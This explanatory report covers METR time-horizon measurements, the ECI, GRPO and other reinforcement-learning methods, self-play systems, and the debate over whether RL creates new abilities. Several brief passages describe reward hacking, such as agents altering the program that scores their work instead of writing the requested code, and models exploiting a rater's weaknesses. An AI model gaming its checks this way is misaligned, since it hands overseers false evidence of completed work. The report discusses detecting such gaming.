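Every time horizon depends on how long the tasks take humans, and METR has not measured all of those times. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid human measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. The share is much higher for the long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times in January 2026, and most of the times in the November set are estimates too. Measuring them would be expensive, since each attempt at a 40-hour task takes a specialist a full working week.

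If every task really takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task is worse, because it distorts the doubling time. Suppose experts overestimate long tasks, so that a task ten times as long as another appears to be 16 times as long. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would then correspond to a true one of about 4.3 months.

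*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results in November, treating human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. If METR's timings were all off by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some specialists fail is harder than it appears from the successful specialists' times alone.

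ErnestScribbler could not test for one further bias because the necessary data are not public. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger specialists, who would finish them sooner than the people who did the easy tasks would have. If so, long tasks look shorter than they are, and the horizon is growing faster than METR estimates.

### Few long tasks and disputed successes

The January tasks had become too easy for the best models within a few months. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When an agent solves nearly every task, the results give little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would fall to one half. According to *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. The essay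 abandons the expectation that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and METR's November results support that change.

The uncertainty was already large before this. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 5.3 hours, with a range of 2.8 to 12.2 hours. The software that runs the agents also affects the results. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes in METR's old system and 164 minutes in the new one, although results differed little between the two systems on average.

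Some apparent successes don't count because the agent gamed the test. For example, an agent might alter the program that scores its work instead of writing the requested code. METR looks for such reward hacking with language models and keyword searches, and several people review suspicious attempts before changing a score. The horizon will be too long if they miss a hack and too short if they reject a legitimate success. In January METR also changed or removed tasks that agents could easily exploit. As models get better at finding loopholes, the horizon will depend more on these decisions, especially at the top of the range, where a few tasks have a large effect.

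Another criticism is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on actual work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's trend implies. METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Its time horizon is best read as a measure of performance on well-specified technical work.

### The problem of units

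Equal increases in the time a task takes humans may not be equal increases in its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian used the agents' results to estimate how hard each task was for AI, then compared those estimates with the human times. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

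GPT-4o (May 2024) had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had one of about an hour. Most of that rise was in the easy stretch, so METR's chart probably exaggerates progress in those months compared with later ones. This can't explain all of the acceleration in 2024, because the ECI also shows it and doesn't use human times. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

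A deeper problem is that the ECI has no natural unit. Its two fixed points are conventions, like the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. Replacing each score x with 2^(x/10) would preserve every model's rank but turn a steady rise of 14 points a year into a 2.6-fold increase every year. The same progress can therefore look linear or exponential, depending on the scale. Whether progress is accelerating can also depend on the scale, if the change in pace is gradual.

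This objection is weaker against a sudden change of pace. Any smooth rescaling stretches the scale by the same factor just below and just above a given level, so it cannot straighten a sharp bend. The break in 2024 is therefore a firmer finding than any claim about the curve's overall shape.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number also oversimplifies. Two models with the same ECI may be good at different things, and developers can optimise a model for popular benchmarks without making it better at anything else. But a model has to do well on many different tests to get a high ECI, so the index is harder to inflate than the score on any one test.

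### Which curve fits?

METR fitted an exponential curve to its first time-horizon results, but the time horizon has grown faster for models released since 2024. Two straight lines fit the ECI best, with the slope increasing when reasoning models appeared. Epoch's tests could not rule out several other accelerating curves for either measure, so they do not establish a precise growth rate.

Growth trends that differed only slightly in the past can differ enormously in the future. The table below shows horizons in hours of human work, starting from 40 hours and assuming that the next doubling takes 3.6 months. In the first row, each doubling takes 5% longer than the one before, and in the last, each takes 5% less time.

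| Time per doubling | A year ago | Now | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 5% each time | 3.0 | 40 | 360 | 2,400 | 13,000 |
| Stays the same | 4.0 | 40 | 400 | 4,100 | 41,000 |
| Shrinks by 5% each time | 5.0 | 40 | 470 | 9,600 | 470,000 |

All three values for a year ago lie within METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5, so that measurement was not enough to distinguish the curves. After three years, the task length is about 6 working years on the slowest curve and more than 200 on the fastest. The last row is a hyperbola, which would become infinite after six years.

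Predictions about the future shape of growth therefore need an argument about what drives progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January results, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. This is because developers can multiply a small budget item many times over in a year, but a large one can only grow about as fast as the whole budget. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of this slowdown yet.

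## How do AI systems learn from their own errors?

AI capabilities have grown faster since 2024, and heavier use of reinforcement learning is a likely cause. After a program scores a model's attempt at a task, the training software works out which parts of the attempt helped or hurt the score and adjusts the model's weights. The slightly changed model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

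Pretraining also corrects a model's errors, using text that supplies the right answer at every word. In reinforcement learning, the model may get a single score for pages of work, which doesn't show where it went wrong or what a correct solution looks like. Training has to get this information by comparing better and worse attempts.

Many developers make this comparison with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call it the workhorse of training on verifiable tasks. Leading AI companies keep many details of their training secret, but GRPO shows the principle.

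### One update with eight attempts

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem whose answer is 42. The model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and picks each one partly at random, so the attempts will differ. Two of them end with 42. A program that checks only the final answer, not the reasoning, gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0.

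The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25. GRPO scores each attempt relative to that average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary. Here it is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The right attempts get the larger number because they are rarer, and the eight advantages add up to zero.

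GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If a wrong attempt contains nine sound steps and one mistake, the update makes all ten less likely. The method still works over many attempts because the sound steps also appear in correct attempts, which make them more likely again, while the mistake appears mostly in wrong ones.

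An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses a second neural network to predict the final score from each point in the answer, so that training can assign credit to individual parts. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain that the final score is hard to predict partway through a long answer because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote. The second network is also usually about as large as the model being trained, which makes training more expensive.

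The last step is to change the weights. For each attempt, the software calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the logarithm of that attempt's probability. This list of effects is called the gradient. The update is then:

change in weights = step size × average of (advantage × gradient)

The arithmetic is easy to follow in a model with only one weight, w. Its chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−w)), which is 25% when w is −1.10. The gradient is 0.75 for a right attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. The average over the eight attempts is (2 × 1.73 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.58 × 0.25) / 8, or 0.43. With a step size of 0.1, w rises to about −1.06 and the chance of success to 25.8%. About 25 such updates would raise that chance to 50%. A real model can have hundreds of billions of weights, and DeepSeek used a step size of 0.000003.

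Developers also limit how far one update can move the model. Under a common setting, an update stops raising a token's probability once that probability has grown by 20%. *DAPO* (2025), a report by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that a token with a 1% chance can then rise only to 1.2%, while one with a 90% chance has no effective limit, so the rule mostly holds back unusual ideas. In the researchers' first runs, the model's attempts at some problems became nearly identical. Raising the upper limit from 20% to 28% kept them more varied.

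### No signal from unanimous groups

GRPO depends on that variety. If all eight attempts fail, the average reward is 0 and every attempt equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight succeed. Bay and Yearick proved that for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For eight attempts, this gives:

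| Right attempts | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt | Relative size of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

A system learns only from tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, fewer than 1% of its groups of eight attempts will be all successes or all failures. At a 5% chance, 66% of groups contain only failures, and at a 0.1% chance, 99% do. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of eight-attempt groups would give no learning signal on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates.

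More attempts per problem help, but they take a lot of compute. To get 95% of the signal that a very large group of attempts would give, a problem with a 50% success rate needs 11 attempts and one with a 5% success rate needs 69.

*DAPO* dropped groups of attempts that were all correct or all incorrect, and kept sampling until each batch contained only mixed groups. This raised the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the paper's changes. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that this filter still makes too little use of rare successes on hard problems, and proposes giving those successes extra weight.

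Filtering saves computing time but does not give the model anything new to learn. As the model improves, it solves more of its training problems on every attempt and stops learning from them. Developers therefore need a steady supply of harder problems that the model can still sometimes solve.

### AlphaGo Zero

In a two-player game, a program can get a supply of better and worse performances to compare by playing against itself. Its opponent is always exactly as strong as it is, and every game of Go has a winner and a loser. In 2017 DeepMind used this idea for AlphaGo Zero, the successor to its 2016 system AlphaGo. AlphaGo had first learned from human experts' games, while AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and random moves.

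*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero learns. A neural network takes the board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search program uses these outputs to explore 1,600 possible continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimate comes closer to the actual result. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

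This assigns credit much more finely than GRPO does. The network gets a corrected set of probabilities for every position rather than one mark for the whole game. The search can provide these probabilities because it has the exact rules and can simulate the result of any move.

After 4.9 million games in three days, AlphaGo Zero beat the 2016 version of AlphaGo 100–0. A larger AlphaGo Zero network trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same learning method but began with human games, and it had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

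The team also trained an identical network to imitate human experts. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught one did, but within 24 hours the self-taught program was beating it. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences of moves and later preferred some that people had not known. It learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in its training.

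Go has exact rules and an undisputed final score, and a computer can easily play it millions of times. For years, such results were mostly limited to games and simulations because they depended on these conditions. Language models could handle a much wider range of tasks, but they learned mainly by imitation.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that simple trial and error could greatly improve a language model's reasoning. Its researchers took DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained, and applied GRPO without first training the model on worked solutions. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. During training, the model attempted each question 16 times. It earned one reward for a correct final answer or for code that passed its tests, and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

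Each update used 512 attempts across 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 updates. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's. When the researchers took the most common of several answers to each question, the score reached 86.7%.

The reward did not favour any particular way of reasoning, yet the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to check its work, go back and try other approaches, and its use of the word "wait" rose sharply during training. Long answers with self-correction were more often right, so training made them more common. Human choices also contributed. Scores and answer lengths both jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length.

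The base model mattered too. Guo and colleagues report that its pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. They say this material enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. Researchers still dispute whether such reinforcement learning creates new abilities or mainly makes existing ones more reliable.

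R1-Zero also had faults that the reward didn't penalise. It mixed English and Chinese within an answer, and its reasoning was hard to read. To build DeepSeek-R1, the public version, the company added thousands of examples of readable reasoning that people had helped write and check, and later added rewards for general helpfulness.

Test scores after each stage show that improvement closely follows the reward. A round of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%, but the score on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. After another stage of training on written examples, a final round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpfulness, raised ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3 and AIME only from 78.1% to 79.8%. No program can check helpfulness directly, so another model rated the answers. The researchers used these ratings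 only for the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because with longer training the model might have learned to exploit the rater's weaknesses.

### Systems that set their own problems

R1-Zero practised on questions that people had collected. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model write its own problems and then solve them. All of the problems involve a short computer program, an input and an output. Take a program that doubles a number and adds one, which turns 3 into 7. The model can practise on it in three ways:

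- Given the program and the input 3, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it.
- Given several pairs of inputs and outputs, write a program that fits them.

The model doesn't have to supply the right answer to a problem it invents, because running the code in the programming language Python produces the answer. Python also rejects proposed programs that crash, use certain risky functions or give different results when run twice.

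As solver, the model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer. As proposer, it gets 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds. A problem solved in two of eight attempts earns the proposer 0.75, and one solved in seven of eight earns 0.125. This rewards the model for writing problems that are hard but solvable, and for making them harder as it improves.

Training began with one example, a program that returns its input. A small model specialised in code, with 7 billion weights, improved its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of that size, trained on 57,000 questions from people, had scored 48.6. Although all the practice problems involved code, the mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1.

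Three of the comparison models, all trained on human-collected mathematics questions, still scored higher than Absolute Zero in mathematics. Absolute Zero's gains depended on the starting model. Code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. A model from Meta's Llama family, which was much weaker at the start, gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from ordinary training on human-collected questions.

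Researchers soon extended the idea beyond code. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), one model writes questions that require searching for information and another answers them. The resulting search agents matched or beat strong agents trained on questions and answers prepared by people. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies the method to models that work with images. One model proposes a question about an image, a second writes code that draws the image, and a third answers the question. *Spatial-Zero* (November 2026) generates problems about the positions of objects in space. The problems became harder over three rounds as the system got better at constructing the scenes.

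*Learning What to Practice* (2026) presents another successor, DiagEvo, which records the recurring causes of a model's mistakes and uses them to generate new questions. Similarly, a teacher might give more problems with minus signs to a student who keeps dropping them.

The hardest part is checking answers that a program can't run. A system called Agent0 accepts whichever answer the model gives most often, but a majority vote can only show that attempts disagree, not which are right. Suppose the right answer is 15, but five of the model's eight attempts give 12. Training would then reward those five attempts and make the error more common.

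The SPICE system instead takes its questions and reference answers from documents. This gives the model facts it may not already have, but people wrote the documents, so *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes fully self-driven improvement in language models as an open problem. *G-Zero* (2026) attempts self-play on open-ended writing. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the proposer and the solver, though a judge that learns alongside them can miss the same errors they do.

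According to another 2026 paper, *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, self-play helps only if the data the model generates contain something new that it can learn. Running a program meets this condition because the result can contradict the model's prediction, but the model's own assessment of its answer often adds no new information.

### What “without explicit instructions” covers

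Systems like these learn without explicit instructions in the sense that nobody shows them how to solve the problems. DeepSeek's researchers didn't teach R1-Zero to check its work, and no Go player showed AlphaGo Zero an opening. But people still decide what counts as success, and they usually choose the tasks and provide a starting model that has learned from human writing.

| System | Source of the tasks | What scores an attempt | Starting point |
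|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Games against itself, in a game people chose | The rules of Go | Random weights |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Questions that people collected | Reference answers and software tests | Pretrained model |
| Absolute Zero | The model, within three types that people designed | Running the code | Pretrained model |
| Agent0 | The model | The most common of its own answers | Pretrained model |
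| SPICE | The model, using documents | Reference answers from the documents | Pretrained model |

AlphaGo Zero depended least on people, but Silver and colleagues report giving it the rules, a scoring system, the grid layout of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. R1-Zero's prompt also included one instruction about method, which was to reason before giving an answer.

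People also choose training tasks partly according to what a program can check. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because their correctness was hard to determine. For DAPO, a language model rewrote mathematics questions so that every answer was a whole number. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the answer to the new question was a + b + c. Such changes make checking more reliable but narrow what the model practises.

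Guo and colleagues overstate what this kind of training can do when they expect models trained this way to surpass people on any task, however complex, that a program can effectively evaluate. A reliable check isn't enough. A computer can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a model that has never produced one scores zero on every attempt, which gives it nothing to learn from. It first has to improve on easier problems that bring the hard one within reach. A check can also reward the wrong thing if a model finds a way to score well without doing the task.

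### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that learning by trial and error will overtake human data as the main source of progress. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. They say imitation is limited because AI companies have used, or soon will use, most of the high-quality human data that could still improve a strong model, and because such data can't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet.

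They argue that a better source must keep improving as the system does, because a strong enough model outgrows any fixed method of generating practice material. An agent's own experience changes with its ability, as AlphaGo Zero's games did. Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that in 2024 became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker.

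To extend this beyond mathematics, Silver and Sutton want rewards based on consequences rather than on experts' opinions. An expert reading a cake recipe can only guess how the cake will taste, while someone who eats the cake can report the result. If training rewards what the expert approves of, the agent can't learn a better recipe that the expert underrates. The same applies to reasoning. An AI that had learned only from the thought of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events through spirits, and would need observations and experiments to find out that this was wrong.

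"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes agents that learn continuously over months or years, act directly in the world as well as talk to people, and develop ways of thinking that need not resemble human language. If a user asked for help with fitness, for example, the system would turn that goal into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. It would then use the user's satisfaction to correct the reward if it led to bad advice. Current systems rarely update their weights from such experience after release.

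Later evidence supports much of the argument. Progress sped up when developers introduced reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The strongest results have come in mathematics, where a proof checker provides the kind of reward that Silver and Sutton recommend.

Their case against human data is weaker. According to the newsletter essay *The Shape of the Ask*, Silver said again in April 2026 that dependence on human-generated data fundamentally limits language models. Seven months later, a language model found much of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a proof that draws on a wide range of earlier number theory. Human writing supplied the knowledge that the model combined in a new way, and evidently did not keep the model at the human level. Experience may well provide most new data in future, but so far it has worked best when added to what people already know.

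Large amounts of experience can also contain less information than they seem to. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information, even if the attempt runs to 32,768 tokens, the initial limit for R1-Zero. A human text of the same length gives the model a correct answer to learn from at every token. Rewards from everyday life would often be even harder to learn from, because they arrive late and have many causes. If a user's resting heart rate falls after three months, the cause may be the agent's advice or a change of job.

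Silver and Sutton acknowledge that physical experience takes time, and suggest that this could naturally slow AI that improves itself. Their example is a new drug, which needs trials in people even if AI designed it. A drug trial can take years to produce one result, whereas AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games a second in its first three days of training.

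## Does learning from errors create new abilities?

Reinforcement learning works by reinforcing success, so it can't help until a model gets something right. Some researchers conclude that it only makes existing abilities more reliable, while others think it can also create new ones. If the first group is right, the gains from trial and error will end once a model reliably does everything it could previously do only occasionally.

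### Counting successes over many tries

To test this, researchers give the *base model*, the model before reinforcement learning, many tries at each problem. They measure *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on one try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model has a 5% chance of solving each on any one try. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@256 is almost 100%, because the chance of 256 failures in a row is about two in a million. Reinforcement learning then raises the chance on one problem to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Pass@1 rises to 45%, while pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve one of the two problems.

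Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training updates | Solved in one try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
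| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Another trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Given enough attempts, base models also overtook their trained versions in programming and in questions about images.

Lucky guesses could inflate such results. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. After they excluded one ambiguous case, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six hardest AIME problems it got right. A program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the programming results showed the same pattern.

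Other studies found that models could already do much of what training appears to add. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 tries at each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once, and almost a quarter of its individual tries succeeded.

A model can lose solutions during training because training concentrates its attempts on the approaches that succeed most often. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) counted how many different first calculations a model tried in 256 attempts at a competition problem. The average fell from 10.2 before training to 3.3 afterwards. But the trained model still solved 190 of 200 problems at least once, compared with 193 for the base model.

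### Longer training and harder problems

These results come from fairly short training, often on problems the base model could already sometimes solve. Yue and colleagues' longest run in the table had 450 updates, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero had 10,400. They left open whether much more training would eventually give a model abilities its base model lacks.

*ProRL* (2025), which introduced a recipe for prolonged training, reported that learning from errors did create new abilities. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 updates on a mix of reasoning tasks. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model found solution strategies beyond its base model's abilities. Progress under ProRL later stalled, but *BroRL* (2025) found that a stalled model improved again when it made more attempts per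 problem.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a test in which a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 tries. The trained model solved 19, none of them among the ten the base model had failed to solve. The team that ran the test therefore cancelled a planned long training run. That was a reasonable way to save money, but 30 problems is a small sample, and the team had not tried anything like ProRL.

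Another approach is to show the model worked solutions before it learns by trial and error. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 tries. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The new models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed every time, but failed on 38 that the base models had solved. Some of this gain probably came from the teacher rather than from trial and error.

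### Building new skills from old ones

Ordinary test problems are poor tests of new abilities, because nobody knows exactly what a model saw in pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing 25 operations on strings of letters and giving them meaningless names. One operation removes adjacent duplicates, turning "aabbc" into "abc", and another puts marks around each letter. They first taught a model each operation separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that chained two operations, rewarding only correct final answers.

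The model's accuracy on chains of three, which it had never practised, rose from 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%. When the model practised only single operations, its accuracy on these longer chains stayed near zero. On hard problems, the trained model's lead over the base model grew with more tries. On chains of five, it went from 4 points with one try to about 25 points with 1,024. On the easiest problems, the lead shrank with more tries, as Yue and colleagues had found.

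The new skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on three-number puzzles rose from 17% to 35% without any reinforcement learning on Countdown, but the model had to know the basics of the puzzle beforehand.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) watched such a skill form. They pretrained a small model from scratch on an artificial language in which, for example, "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a". During reinforcement learning, the model began to turn "bae" straight into "a", combining the two steps. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries, while the trained model came to solve such problems within 16 tries. These levels were hard because the step-by-step solution exceeded the limit on answer length. The model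 therefore learned valid shortcuts, which is a narrower achievement than learning steps it lacked entirely.

The same study shows why it helps to learn from errors as well as successes. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate its successful attempts, it improved quickly and then stalled. Some successful attempts contain invalid steps that happen to do no harm, and imitation copies those too. Reinforcement learning also makes steps less likely if they appear more often in failures, so the invalid steps became rare. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that imitating successes barely helped with longer chains.

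Models that have separate skills don't always learn to combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped a model solve problems with more than two parts only if the model had already seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, the model didn't improve, even though it had each separate skill. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models that had practised two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems requiring a new kind of strategy. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, too, shortcuts appeared reliably only if the model had seen the basic steps performed in sequence during pretraining.

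*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training narrowed the range of problems a model could solve on some tasks and widened it on others. After training on mathematics, Qwen3-14B usually did better with one try and worse with 1,024, especially on mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, the share of problems solved in one try rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved at least once in 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%. The paper also shows mathematically that training can produce such gains without creating a new strategy, by making a very rare one more common. So a higher success rate over 1,024 tries doesn't prove that the model has gained a new ability.

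### When reliability amounts to a new ability

Part of the dispute is about what counts as "new". A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited tries even an untrained model would eventually write out any proof. In practice, success has to be common enough for someone to find it.

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million tries. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve it 36% of the time. It has learned no new step, yet it can now do something that was practically impossible before. Training would have to start on shorter problems, such as five-step ones, which the model solves 3% of the time at first, and move to longer ones as the steps become reliable.

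This makes the finding that training "only" improves reliability less discouraging than it sounds. On long tasks, small improvements in each step multiply.

### What the proofs of 2026 add

The mathematical results of 2026 show that models can do more than repeat solutions they have read. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found proofs of VP ≠ VNP with little human help, and nobody had written one before. The public experiments described above used much smaller models and far less training, so their failures may be weak evidence about the strongest systems.

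But the proofs don't show that reinforcement learning created the ability to find them. Testing this would require giving the same problem to the same model before reinforcement learning, with the same tools and number of tries. The companies have not disclosed enough about their training for outsiders to make this comparison. Better pretraining or longer computation for each answer might account for much of the improvement.

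A reliable proof checker also makes rare successes usable. If a model finds a proof once in 10,000 tries, a company can run 10,000 tries and publish the one that passes. The published proof would demonstrate a high pass@10,000 but would be little evidence about pass@1. Even if a base model failed 10,000 times in a row, its success rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 3,000.

### Returns that level off

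Khatri and colleagues asked how much a model gains as developers spend more computing power on reinforcement learning. They used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to compare training methods, mostly on mathematics. An S-shaped curve fitted the results well:

share of the possible gain achieved = 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the computing power used so far, C_mid is the amount that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. With B = 2, close to the value for one of the paper's best runs, three times C_mid achieves 90% of the gain and ten times achieves 99%, so computing power beyond that can add at most the last 1%.

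The curve predicted real training well. In the longest run, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of training and correctly forecast the next 50,000. They estimated that their best method, used on a model with 8 billion weights, could reach at most 61% on unseen problems of the same kind.

That ceiling is specific to a particular model, method and set of training problems. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Longer answers raised it too, and a larger model surpassed the small one's performance with a sixth of the training. A percentage score also has to level off at or below 100%, and the researchers reused the same set of about 52,000 training problems throughout. Their results show that one method stops producing gains on one set of problems, and developers can change both. Cheng and colleagues also found that how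 well such curves predict later training depends on the training mix and the field being tested, so forecasts can be less dependable elsewhere.

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford is more pessimistic about returns. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he uses OpenAI's published results to compare training a model for longer with letting it compute for longer before each answer. A gain that takes 100 times as much computing per answer would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Companies could manage such increases at first because they started from very little. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, for example, used only 3.75% as much computing power as its pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly,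 and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales.

### One bit per attempt

Ord has also proposed a reason why reinforcement learning might be inefficient. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he measures feedback in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose outcomes are equally likely. A right-or-wrong score often supplies less than its maximum of one bit. If the chance of success is p, the average information is:

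−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.29 bits when it is 5%, and about 0.01 bits when it is 0.1%.

Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits of new information late in pretraining. Ten thousand tokens of text would therefore supply around 30,000 bits, while a reasoning attempt of the same length supplies at most one bit. An agent working on a long task may produce a million tokens before it gets a score, which makes the gap a hundred times wider. The gap would be wider still for month-long projects scored only at the end.

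These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord acknowledges that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a program works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a careless forum comment. DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows that a small number of useful bits can improve a model substantially. It received two rewards on each of its 5.3 million attempts, each carrying at most one bit, so its training supplied at most about 1.3 megabytes, less than many digital photographs. That could hardly have taught the model mathematics from nothing, but it was enough to raise its AIME score fivefold.

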